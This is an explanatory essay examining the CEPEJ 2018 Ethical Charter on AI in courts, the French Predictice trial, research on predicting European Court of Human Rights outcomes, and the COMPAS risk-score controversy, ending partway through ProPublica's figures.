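# The CEPEJ Charter's study of AI in courts and "predictive justice"

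## From the French trial of 2017 to the Charter of 2018

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ, from its French initials) is a body of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg organisation whose members have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union's Commission in Brussels. The Council's Committee of Ministers set up CEPEJ at the end of 2002 (Oberto 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*). Its members are experts from the Council's member states (47 in 2018), and most come from justice ministries or from the councils that oversee judges. When it announced the Charter, the Council of Europe (2018) described their task as improving "the quality and efficiency" of Europe's courts and strengthening the confidence of the people who use them.

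At a plenary meeting on 3 and 4 December 2018 the commission adopted the document that is the subject here, CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), from now on "the Charter". It opens with five principles for anyone who builds, buys or regulates software that processes court decisions:

- respect for fundamental rights;
- non-discrimination;
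- quality and security, which includes taking judgments from certified sources and leaving them unaltered;
- transparency, impartiality and fairness, with outside audits;
- "under user control", meaning that judges can go back to the decisions behind a result and depart from it, and that litigants know when software has handled their case.

The principles take up a few of the document's 55 pages. An expert study of AI in the courts ("the study"), printed as Appendix I, fills about 35. Appendix II sorts uses of AI into four categories, from those to encourage to those that call for "the most extreme reservations". A glossary and a self-assessment checklist complete the document.

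None of this is binding law. Oberto, president of a CEPEJ working group, lists the Charter among "soft law rules". In a presentation note issued as the meeting closed, the commission's secretariat hoped that the principles would become a "reference point" for courts and politicians (CEPEJ, 2018). Public bodies and firms that do not follow a principle should, ideally, explain why, but they face no penalty if they don't, and a good score on the checklist is not a certification. The study has even less authority, because CEPEJ "formally adopts" only the five principles in the Charter's introduction, and the study appears under the names of the experts who prepared it.

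Two of those experts were the main authors, and both had ties to the evidence they were assessing. Xavier Ronsin was First President (head) of the Court of Appeal of Rennes, one of two French courts that had tested case-analysis software in 2017. Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, had co-written the best-known experiment on inferring court outcomes from text, which the study criticises. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge and data protection specialist, contributed, and five further experts from Italy, France, the Netherlands and Slovenia helped to refine the text. The study gives Ronsin's post on its title page and Lampos's name in its footnotes, but does not mention these ties where it discusses the trial and the experiment.

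### Software that learns from judgments

Machine learning derives a model from examples, so programmers don't have to write its rules by hand. Earlier, in the 1980s and 1990s, they built "expert systems", which chained together handwritten rules to imitate a specialist's reasoning. According to CEPEJ, these systems became unmanageable at some 200 to 300 rules. Law has many more rules than that, and their meaning changes with the facts.

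Machine-learning software is trained on decided cases. It treats the facts and reasoning of each judgment as inputs and the operative part, where the court states who wins and how much, as the output. It then looks for features of the inputs that tend to accompany particular results. In divorce cases, the features might be the length of the marriage, each spouse's income and whether there was adultery, and the output is the sum that one spouse must pay the other. A user who enters the details of a new divorce gets a likely range or a probability of success. The program bases this on the results of cases that resemble the new one on the features it uses, and it never applies a rule of law.

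The study's chapter on method wrongly calls reinforcement learning, in which a program collects rewards by trial and error, the most prominent kind of machine learning. The procedure it describes for judgments is supervised learning, in which each example is labelled with its answer, here the court's decision.

Firms sell such software as "predictive justice". The study recommends dropping the term as "ambiguous and misleading", partly because "prediction" suggests clairvoyance, while these programs only extrapolate from past decisions. The industry was nevertheless attached to the term. Louis Larret-Chahine, co-founder of the French firm Predictice, used it in the title of an article published three months before the Charter, *L’éthique de la justice prédictive* (2018).

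The label also covers two tasks of very different difficulty. In outcome classification, a program infers the result of a decided case from text written by the court that decided it. In outcome forecasting, which is what a litigant wants, it estimates the result from what was available beforehand: the claim, the evidence and the parties' arguments. Much of the software of the time, including the product that the French courts tried, did neither and only computed statistics on past awards.

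### The open data law

All of this requires large numbers of judgments, which France had just promised to release. Before the Law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016, the authorities selected decisions "of particular interest" for publication. Articles 20 and 21 of that law made every decision publishable unless a statute makes an exception, but only after a check on the risk that readers could identify the people involved.

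"Open data" here means the whole collection of judgments, available as a database that a firm can download and feed to its software. The government site Légifrance already let anyone read decisions one by one, but access to the full database has different implications for both privacy and business.

The promise took time to carry out. In May 2017 the justice minister asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor at the Sorbonne, to lead a mission to prepare the implementing rules. In a reply to a senator at the end of that year, published as the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2017), the ministry still described the opening of court decisions as a future step. A firm that wanted a full set of appeal judgments in early 2017 therefore depended on the ministry's goodwill.

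### Predictice in Rennes and Douai

Predictice had earned some. On 16 November 2016 the government's directorate for legal and administrative information gave out prizes for "open case law" at a hackathon, a short programming contest, and the firm was among the winners with a tool for calculating the sums that a court awards. (Other accounts put the prize in December 2016 or even December 2017. The November date is the ministry's own, and it fits a decree creating the prize that same month.)

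*Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, by the sociologists Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), gives the most detailed history of what followed. It calls the firm "PréviCompute", but the prize, the dates and the two appeal courts make the firm easy to identify. The winning application covered compensation for dismissal and payments between divorcing spouses. The firm could use the prize money to develop it, and then, with the ministry's support, negotiated a contract for a trial in the courts. Opinion inside the company was divided, but one member, who had trained as a lawyer, pushed the idea through.

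The ministry proposed the trial, and the appeal courts of Rennes, in Brittany, and Douai, in the north, agreed to it. The software analysed civil, employment and commercial decisions from all the French courts of appeal. These decisions were held in JURICA, an internal database that judges had been able to consult free of charge for years and that the ministry opened specially to the firm. In return, the firm offered figures on the sums the two courts awarded and a geographical breakdown of how awards differed in similar cases. The declared purpose was to promote citizens' equality before the law by reducing excessive variation between courts.

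Licoppe and Dumoulin followed the trial at one of the two sites, which they don't name. It was probably Douai, not Ronsin's court, because they mention that the local bar had announced its own test with about fifteen law firms, and the article they cite for this concerns the bar of Lille, which is in Douai's district. The court's first president backed the trial, a judge acted as go-between with the company, and a call went out for volunteers. At the launch meeting in the spring, some of the volunteers could not connect to the court's wireless network. The court's computers still ran a version of WordPerfect that its maker no longer updated, and they were so old that many of the judges saw only a degraded form of the interface. The tool was in use for about three months.

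The justice ministry and the first presidency of the Rennes court (Ronsin's office) gave their assessment of the software in a joint statement on 9 October 2017. *French Magistrates See ‘No Additional Value’ in Predictive Legal AI*, on the trade site Artificial Lawyer, reprints the statement in full. The ministry and the court said that everyone recognised the approach as modern, but that the software needed substantial improvement and "as it stands" brought no added value to judges, who already had high-quality tools for analysing the case law of the appeal courts and of the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court. The ministry would consider a new phase with volunteers from other appeal courts once the firm had developed the product further.

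### How the verdict hardened

Fourteen months later, the study judged the software more harshly. It repeated the finding of no added value, still limited to "the tested version of the software", but added a second finding that it presented as more significant. The software had produced "aberrant or inappropriate results" because it confused the mere occurrence of words in a judgment with the causes that had decided the case. The study's main text went further, stating that the trial clearly demonstrates that attractive talk about an AI product can hide "unacceptable design flaws and totally erroneous analysis results". The study no longer mentioned a possible new phase.

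The diagnosis is plausible. Besides the court's own decision, an appeal judgment recites what each side asked for, what the lower court awarded and which arguments failed. Suppose an employee claims €60,000 for harassment and unfair dismissal, and the court rejects the harassment claim and awards €15,000 for the dismissal. The word "harassment" may occur twenty times in that judgment. A program that links words to sums could easily record it as a harassment case with a €15,000 award, or pick out the wrong sum. This example is invented because neither the joint statement nor the study reproduces any wrong output.

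The study may describe something that the statement tactfully left out, or the story may have grown sharper in the retelling. Ronsin was well placed to know what had gone wrong at Rennes, and the ministry, which hoped for a second round, had reason to be gentle with a start-up. But Ronsin was also a party to the affair. According to the study, the two courts, the ministry and the company debated the result, each putting its side. The company's side is missing from the published record.

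Fieldwork by Licoppe and Dumoulin offers some check, because neither had a stake in the product. They interviewed the firm's project leader twice and four of the judges, whom they count as half of the participants and probably the more committed half. All four had tried the software occasionally and lost interest. They said that it returned too many irrelevant results and did not let them search by their own criteria. This is compatible with the study's diagnosis, since a program that matches words without identifying their role will return many irrelevant cases. But the judges' complaint is much milder than that diagnosis. Irrelevant results are a common fault of poor search engines, and nothing in the reported interviews suggests that the judges had caught the software making grave errors about why cases were decided as they were.

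The interviews also explain the phrase "no added value" better than the official texts do. Judges in the employment chamber already had a spreadsheet, made by a colleague and reworked by others, that gave compensation for unfair dismissal by age and length of service. For bodily injury, they had a national reference guide that the judges' training school distributed and taught. Such tables of usual awards (*barèmes* in French, "scales" in the study's English) already did much of what Predictice was offering, and judges had built them and could adjust them. One of the four remarked that people had been trying to harmonise awards before a software company got involved.

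One use of the tool did catch on. It could isolate the decisions of one judge or one court, and several of the judges looked up their own and compared them with the average. The project leader remembered one nudging a colleague and saying, see, I told you that you were below. Licoppe and Dumoulin rightly take this seriously. A judge who learns that his awards are below the mean may move towards it, whether or not anyone has asked him to, and if the software has misread some of the judgments behind the mean, he will be moving towards a wrong number. The Charter's study discusses at length the risk of averages turning into norms, but it doesn't include this scene, which is the best evidence of that risk from the French episode.

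### The company's side

Predictice's side of the story comes mainly from its project leader, as reported by the sociologists Licoppe and Dumoulin. He had run similar sessions with law firms and insurers, the company's usual customers, and was used to people who were curious and enjoyed a break from routine. At the court, one judge greeted him with "here comes the nightmare", and the others worked alone without discussing their cases. Licoppe and Dumoulin doubt that this was hostility to technology, since three of the four judges they interviewed spoke of their own curiosity. French trial and appeal judges prepare their files alone, and they used the software the same way. The firm is partly excused by these work habits and the court's ageing computers, because the judges had little time for the software and their machines could not display it properly.

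The commentary in Artificial Lawyer defended the software on different grounds. It argued that an experienced lawyer with unlimited time might match the software, but that the software is much faster, and that the judges "didn't get it". Speed is a fair question, but none of the accounts measures time saved or lost. The article also describes French magistrates as something like investigating prosecutors, who could spend the hours they gained collecting evidence and interviewing suspects. The volunteers were sitting judges in civil matters, and a fast answer that they have to check against the file may save them no time.

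Another sympathetic account, *Les juges et la justice prédictive* (2022), calls the verdicts mixed and adds that such tools kept spreading in France anyway. All four judges saw a use for them outside the courtroom, where they thought the figures could help lawyers set their claims better and settle more of the standard cases. One pointed out that accident victims could see when an insurer's offer was below what courts usually award, as he thought first offers tended to be.

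### What so small a trial can show

None of these accounts gives an error rate for the trial. The ministry gave none in October 2017 or in its reply to the senator that December, which repeats the verdict almost word for word but leaves out the new phase. In January 2020 it returned to the subject in a reply to a deputy, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique*. By then it had concluded that both judges and lawyers had found the software unsuited to their needs. The only error rate in that reply, at least 20 per cent wrong answers, is for a British experiment. The ministry calls the experiment HART, which is a police tool for estimating whether suspects will reoffend, but the description plainly refers to the London experiment in the paper Lampos co-wrote.

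The second phase seems to have lapsed. The 2020 reply treats the trial as finished and then discusses DataJust and OpenJustice, projects that the ministry was supporting with the state's data office. There is no known later account of Predictice returning to the appeal courts.

If four judges were half of the participants, about eight people took part at the site that the sociologists studied. Nobody has published the number for Rennes. The participants were volunteers who used the product on and off for three months, and no one appears to have recorded how many searches they ran or how many results were wrong. Without both counts, it is impossible to tell whether one result in five was aberrant or one in five hundred. The trial also did not test forecasting, which would have required recording the software's estimates in pending cases and comparing them with the eventual judgments, preferably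 alongside estimates from the judges' own spreadsheet. The study concedes that the product was "in reality" an analysis of past appeal decisions, so it is especially odd to cite the trial as evidence on whether software can anticipate new ones.

The trial could still show that a kind of error occurs, because one wrong result is enough to prove it and judges who know the case law are the right people to spot it. It is also decent evidence that the 2017 version was not worth a French appeal judge's time, since even willing users gave up on it. Neither finding is much evidence about a later version, or about lawyers, who have no court spreadsheet to use instead.

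The trial carried more weight in Strasbourg than this because CEPEJ had little other evidence. In April 2018 it sent an online survey on AI in the courts to its members and to civil society. Few replied, and some companies were unreceptive, so the experts relied on published literature. A study session with invited specialists followed in June and a conference in Riga in September, both listed on the Council of Europe's *CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* page. By December, Rennes and Douai were still the only courts whose experience with such software the study described in any detail. Its chapter on civil justice opens with the judgment that machine learning could not yet reliably predict court decisions. The trial is too little evidence for so broad a claim, since it involved about eight volunteers at one court and an unknown number at the other,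 and the product did not forecast anything.

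## The case against prediction from correlations, and later tests of it

The study had better evidence on forecasting available from the London experiment that Lampos had helped to run. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a program to infer from the text of a case whether the Strasbourg court had found a violation of the Convention. Their best version was right 79 per cent of the time. The study's experts did not dispute this figure but denied that it measured prediction. They used the experiment to support a general argument that correlations in old judgments cannot predict new ones.

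### How the London experiment worked

The sample held 584 cases in English: 250 on Article 3 of the Convention (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). For each article, the researchers took every case with the less common result and drew an equal number at random from the rest. Half the cases were therefore violations, and random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

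They removed the operative part of each judgment, along with very common words, and counted the N-grams that remained, here sequences of one to four words such as "police officer" or "residence permit". They kept the 2,000 most frequent for each article, so each case became a list of 2,000 frequencies, with no grammar and almost no word order. They also grouped sequences that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". One topic contained "prison", "overcrowding", "food" and similar words.

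The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each feature's frequency in the case by a weight and adds up the products. It predicts "violation" if the total falls on one side of a threshold and "no violation" if it falls on the other. Training chooses the weights that separate the two groups of cases by the widest margin. The prison topic got a weight of +11.7, towards violation, and a topic about migration got −13.5.

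The researchers tested the program with tenfold cross-validation, so that no model was tested on a case it had trained on. They divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

Predictions from the court's account of the circumstances of the case were 76 per cent accurate, compared with 62 per cent for the law section, which contains the legal arguments and the court's reasoning. Topics gave 78 per cent, and topics combined with circumstances gave the 79 per cent that made the experiment well known. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no law section in the data. They explain that these were inadmissible cases, which end without a violation. That cannot account for all 360,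 because the sample contained only 292 cases without a violation, so at least 68 of the violation cases must have lacked the section too. The law section's low accuracy may be due more to missing text than to how judges think.

### Text that the court wrote itself

The study's main objection is that the program read text written by the court itself. Choosing the relevant facts is part of deciding a case, and by the time the court writes them up, it knows, or nearly knows, the result. The program therefore classified outcomes rather than predicting them. CEPEJ adds that an applicant's original account must first pass a strict admissibility check, which some 70,000 applications failed in 2017.

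Aletras and colleagues had conceded much of this two years earlier. They had no access to applications or briefs, so they used judgments as a "crude" proxy, and they warned that the court might word the facts to suit its decision. They thought this danger was limited because the court mostly takes its facts from the national courts, it has to sound neutral, and the parties seldom dispute the facts as it states them. They also reported that in 2015 the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications. A prospective applicant's chances are therefore much lower than the even odds in the sample.

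The study overstates its case when it describes the program's material as largely derived from the judges' reasoning, since the most useful single section was the account of the circumstances. That description fits the topics better. One of the topics for Article 8 consists mostly of fragments of the article itself ("prevention disorder crime"), which the court would quote when discussing the law. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) adds that the London data still contained passages in which the court refers to the outcome, and that these made the score too high.

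### Correlation without reasoning

The broader argument behind this objection is that a judge has to decide which facts are proven, which rule applies, what the rule means in the case and which of several conflicting sources prevails. A model that matches words to results does none of this, and it cannot tell a lawful argument from an unlawful one. According to the experts, judgments also do not record how judges really decide. Judges write the sequence of rule, facts and conclusion afterwards, partly to convince themselves that the solution is valid, and this account leaves out some of what influenced them.

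All of this counts heavily against software that is supposed to explain decisions, because an explanation has to identify causes, meaning the things that would have changed the result had they been different. A forecast only has to come true, and to keep coming true on new cases. A court clerk who has watched the same judge for twenty years may be good at predicting her decisions even if he explains them badly. A program's inability to reason does not prove that its answers are wrong. The study compares predictive software to online translators, which it says match groups of words without understanding them, and people found those translators useful in 2018.

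Missing causes do limit accuracy. If a judge's mood decides one case in ten, a model without data on moods will get some of those cases wrong, but it may still do well on the other nine. The experts could have developed their point about reasons written afterwards further, because it is a stronger objection to how researchers test their models than to prediction itself. If judges select facts that fit the result, those facts reveal the result, and a model will do much better on judgments than on the papers a litigant has before the ruling.

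Whether a prediction needs an explanation depends on who uses it. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, argue that if a judge can learn anything useful about an individual case from such a program, it is from the program's explanations and not its predictions. Galli and Sartor, in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (2023), also distinguish anticipating a decision from guiding the person who makes it, but they call outcome prediction largely useless without an explanation. That seems right for a judge, who owes the parties reasons, but less convincing for an insurer with a thousand claims who wants to know how much money to set aside.

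### Chance patterns in large data

The experts also warn that the larger the database, the more false correlations it will contain. They take this from the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who drew on Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough collection must contain regular patterns, even if it was put together at random. (Among any six people, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.) According to CEPEJ's account of their argument, no algorithm seems able to tell these patterns from ones that reflect a cause. The experts first advise against generalising this too hastily, but in chapter 9 they treat the presence of such correlations as "obvious".

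Chance correlations can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose a study has 584 cases, half of them violations, and tests 2,000 word features that have nothing to do with the result. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, which accepts a one-in-twenty risk of seeing a link where none exists, about 100 features (2,000 × 0.05) will pass. If those 100 then vote on each case, each in the direction of its apparent link, the vote will sort about 83 per cent of the same 584 cases correctly, assuming the features are independent and roughly normally distributed. That is better than the London score, but the vote would do no better than chance on new cases.

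On new cases, the vote is right half the time, and only about five of the 100 features would pass the test again, some of them pointing the other way. Researchers hold cases back from training to detect this problem. Aletras and colleagues did so and reported 79 per cent accuracy. Guessing on 584 balanced cases would rarely score outside the range of 46 to 54 per cent, so chance patterns cannot account for their result.

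More data does not necessarily make the problem worse, either. With 58,400 cases and the same 2,000 features, about 100 features would still pass, but each link would be about ten times weaker, and the vote would correctly sort only 54 per cent of even the cases it was trained on. The warning applies when a researcher tries more patterns as the data grows, or tries many models on the same held-back cases and reports the best. Testing on held-back judgments answers the objection about chance, but it cannot expose a pattern that exists in judgments and is absent from applications, so the objection about the court's own words still applies.

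### What statistics can say about a judge

Some firms claimed to find personal bias in the figures. France had released the names of presiding judges in certain administrative courts, which let developers calculate how often each judge rejected appeals against orders to leave the country. Some commentators announced that artificial intelligence had cast doubt on the judges' impartiality.

The study's soundest argument is that a rejection rate cannot show bias, which would mean that a judge's personality, opinions or religion determined the result. A family court may place more children with their mothers because of the parents' working hours and incomes, the local supply of childcare, or one parent's lack of interest. A court beside a large detention centre hears different deportation cases from a court that rarely hears any. When a panel decides a case, a reader can infer little from its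 president's name about how each member wanted to rule.

In a hypothetical example, Judge A hears 100 appeals, of which 80 are hopeless, and Judge B hears 100, of which 20 are hopeless. Both reject every hopeless appeal and half of the others. A therefore rejects 90 per cent of appeals and B rejects 60 per cent, although they treat like cases alike.

The Charter's study does not discuss one situation in which statistics can be more informative. If a court assigns similar cases to its judges randomly, their caseloads differ only by chance, and a large, lasting gap in results must come from the judges. Even then, the gap does not reveal a motive, since one judge may interpret the statute more strictly.

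Researchers at the University of Groningen, where Medvedeva worked, gave a model only the surnames of the judges who sat in each Strasbourg case, and it classified about 65 per cent of a balanced sample correctly. The judge elected for the accused state always sits on the panel, so the surnames indicate which country is the defendant and roughly when the case was heard. The model also learned from the panel's decision, not from each judge's vote. Surnames can therefore help predict results, but the experiment does not show whether those results depend on who is judging or whether any judge is biased.

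### Training on the past, testing on the future

A model is trained only on past cases, and the study stresses that a new legal rule can invalidate a whole line of reasoning instead of adding to it. When the Groningen researchers drew training and test cases at random from the same years, their model averaged 75 per cent accuracy over nine articles of the Convention, and 77 per cent on the three with the most cases. When they trained it on older cases from those three articles and tested it on later ones, the averages fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, and accuracy got worse as the gap grew. A smaller training set explains little of this, except where the gap was ten years. Galli and Sartor suggest giving recent cases more weight and linking old ones to the legislation they applied, but admit that neither remedy is foolproof. For example, a judge about to apply a familiar rule for the 1,001st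 time may suddenly see that it could be unconstitutional.

These tests still used text from finished judgments. To test real forecasting, Medvedeva and colleagues used communicated cases, the Strasbourg court's term for complaints to which it has asked a government to respond. Some 15 to 20 per cent of applications reach this stage. The court publishes a summary of the applicant's facts and its questions to the state, often years before it rules. The researchers matched these summaries to the eventual results and ran the same models on the same cases twice, once with the early summary and once with the facts from the final judgment. The models included a support vector machine like the one used in London and H-BERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text.

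The scores below are macro F-scores. The F-score for a result combines how often the model is right when it predicts that result with the share of cases with that result that it finds. The macro F-score is the average of the F-scores for the two results. A perfect model scores 1.

| Year of decision | Support vector machine, final judgment | Support vector machine, early summary | H-BERT, final judgment | H-BERT, early summary |
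|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The researchers could not explain why classification did so badly in 2020. In each of the other years, the more advanced model was clearly better at classifying finished cases but little or no better at forecasting, which is harder and is the task litigants care about.

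Forecasting looks even weaker when compared with answering "violation" every time. Of the 540 test cases from 2019, 311 ended in a violation, so that answer would have been right in 58 per cent of them, while the best forecasting model was right in 67 per cent. In 2020, the same answer would have been right in 67 per cent of cases and the best model was right in 65 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so they could not learn which outcome was more common.

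The final judgment is much easier to classify than the early summary, and its length does not explain the difference. When Medvedeva and colleagues shortened the judgment's facts to the length of the summary, the support vector machine did about as well as before. They take this as a sign that the court words the facts in the light of its ruling. But the difference may also arise because the judgment contains information that had not been written down at the earlier stage, above all the government's side of the story, and the test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

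### How few papers forecast

Much of the research literature has the same flaw as the London experiment. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) proposed separate names for finding a verdict in a text, sorting decided cases by outcome, and forecasting. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published since 2014 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7 per cent, used data suitable for forecasting. Three more might have, but their data were private.

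Papers that classify finished judgments report scores of up to 99 per cent, while those that forecast score lower. For forecasts, Medvedeva and McBride list 67 per cent from plaintiffs' claims, 61 per cent from complaints and an F-score of 0.57 for German tax appeals. About 70 per cent is typical for the United States Supreme Court, for which experts code 240 variables per case by hand. One paper reached 79 per cent for that court by adding data such as the weather and news trends, but Calude and Longo argue that larger datasets contain more spurious correlations.

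A model can also score well on average and still fail on one kind of result. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, a 2022 paper, tested a neural network that predicted from the facts of a case which claims the court upheld and which it rejected. The F-score was 75 out of 100 for upheld claims but 10 for rejected ones, so the model would have been of very little use to a client with a weak case.

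### The reply from Bologna

Galli and Sartor accept that classifying differs from forecasting, but think critics of predictive justice often object to the wrong things. They sort seven common objections by how seriously one should take them.

The CEPEJ Charter's study dismisses the fear that software will replace judges. "Giovanni is right" is an opinion when a friend says it in a bar and a binding decision when a judge says it in court, because the law gives judges that power and imposes a procedure on them, and a program has neither. This is a persuasive account of what judging is. The study also claims that no government would give software that power, but this is a forecast, and the study offers little evidence for it. It also rejects the idea that computer code will replace law, since legal rules are too vague and changeable for that.

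Galli and Sartor take more seriously the "herd effect", in which judges follow the software because it shows what most colleagues do. This is close to the concern in the study that averages may become norms. Galli and Sartor reply that printed collections of precedents have the same influence, and that nobody proposes to abolish those. The parallel is imperfect because a precedent comes with reasons that a judge can examine and reject, and an average does not. They partly concede this when they ask for systems that explain their outputs and show minority lines of case law beside the dominant one.

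On data, they agree that a judgment presents the facts as the judge assessed them and may leave out arguments that a lawyer made. They would like future databases to include the essential parts of the parties' pleadings, chosen by the lawyers themselves. This would do much to make real forecasting tests possible, though it raises problems of confidentiality. They call for further work on the remaining objections, which concern opaque models, trade secrecy and the risk of freezing the law.

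### Was failure "inevitable"?

The experts wrote that in the social sciences failure "would even appear inevitable" without a convincing model of cognition. If failure means doing no better than chance, later tests contradict this, because models built without a theory of how judges think have forecast real decisions better than chance, though often by a modest margin. The evidence to 2023 supports the study's milder statement that machine learning could not yet predict decisions reliably.

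H-BERT scored 0.92 on the final judgments of 2019 but 0.64 on the early summaries of the same cases. It had no theory of cognition in either test, so the difference came from the texts and not from the missing theory. Some of what decides a case does not exist when the applicant files it, and a human lawyer would lack it too. A fair test would therefore compare the model with an experienced lawyer who has the same papers.

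All these scores come from systems built in 2023 or earlier. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a document they have never seen, have improved greatly since then, so the scores don't show what a current model could do with a full case file. The experts gave understanding natural language as an example of a task algorithms cannot do, and that example is now much weaker.

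Such models are also harder to test fairly. If a court published its judgment before a model's training data ended, the judgment and press reports about it may be in that data, and the model may reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Deleting the result from the input text does not fix this. A sound test needs cases decided after the training data ended, documents written before the decision, and no access to the web. The safest but slowest method is to record the model's estimate for a pending case and wait for the court to decide.

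## Risk scores in criminal justice: COMPAS and HART, 2016 to 2026

Forecasts of reoffending are easier to check than forecasts of judgments. A researcher can take the risk score someone received after an arrest and see whether the police arrested that person again within two years. The study's chapter on criminal justice relies on two programs that had been tested this way, COMPAS in the United States and HART in the north-east of England. The experts drew some sound warnings from these programs, but their main text misstates the test results.

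### What COMPAS scores

Northpointe, a private company now called Equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation services place, supervise and treat offenders. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom that investigated COMPAS in 2016, reported that the software works from 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records.

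One part of the resulting report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The other gives risk scores from 1 to 10 for the period before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. CEPEJ mentions questions about having a telephone at home and trouble paying bills, which makes the risk scores sound stranger than they probably are. According to Northpointe's own guide, cited in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as drug use and criminal friends. Northpointe keeps the exact weights secret.

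A high risk score means that people with a similar history have reoffended more often than others. It is not the probability that this particular person will reoffend.

### What a judge may do with a score

CEPEJ's experts wrote that judges in certain American states "must" use COMPAS. In Wisconsin, where the best-known case arose, judges are allowed to use it within limits but are not required to.

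Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The report to the judge included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited his COMPAS rating when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

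The Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and when setting the terms of that supervision. The judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a score must also carry written warnings to the judge, including that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some research has found it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

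These limits are hard to apply and to enforce. For a defendant like Loomis, whether he could live safely in the community and whether he should go to prison are nearly the same question. Yet the judge may consider the score in answering the first and may not let it determine the second. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this, although any judge could say so and nobody could check. In a footnote, CEPEJ's experts quote the judgment's passage about how such tools will keep changing, but they leave out the limits.

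### Group data, rehabilitation and secrecy

The experts object that a score lets a group's past behaviour decide how an individual is treated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes an example from the state's corrections department: an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

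Taken as an objection to statistics in general, this would also rule out ordinary judicial reasoning, since a judge who thinks that a man with twelve arrests will probably offend again is also generalising from other people. The objection is stronger when it concerns the purpose of a sentence. CEPEJ's experts imagine a judge who grants bail to a woman despite her risk of reoffending, because her children need her. An accurate score would not make that decision wrong. The Wisconsin court accepted that risk is irrelevant to how much punishment someone deserves, and called the tool a poor fit for deciding the length of a sentence.

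The experts also argue that risk scores clash with European sentencing, which aims at rehabilitation. They cite the French doctrine of "new social defence", developed by the jurist Marc Ancel, and an article of Italy's code of criminal procedure that bars expert opinion on a defendant's character or tendency to commit crime. But the Italian article makes an exception for carrying out sentences, which is when prison services most often assess risk. COMPAS itself began as a tool for choosing treatment, a use of AI that the experts encourage in another footnote. Whether a score conflicts with rehabilitation therefore depends on what happens to people who score high, and there is little conflict if they get a place on a drug programme.

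Their objection to secrecy is the most convincing of the three. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, including one that recorded 12 arrests, but he could not see how much each answer counted. The Supreme Court thought this sufficient, partly because the judge had seen no more than he had. But without knowing the weights, a defendant cannot argue that the formula counts his arrests too heavily. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used gender. CEPEJ's experts want defendants to be able to challenge the weights and the scientific validity of the method, which seems the minimum for a fair hearing.

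The CEPEJ Charter's study overstates how well European law already guarantees people information about the logic of automated decisions. It relies on the right to that information in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But Article 2 of the GDPR excludes the work of authorities that prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate 2016 EU directive covers them, and its right of access does not extend to the logic of a decision.

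### What ProPublica counted

The best-known evidence against COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial scores and matched them to criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and grouped medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk". They then compared the counts for Black and white defendants.

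| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who had received a higher-risk score, was 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

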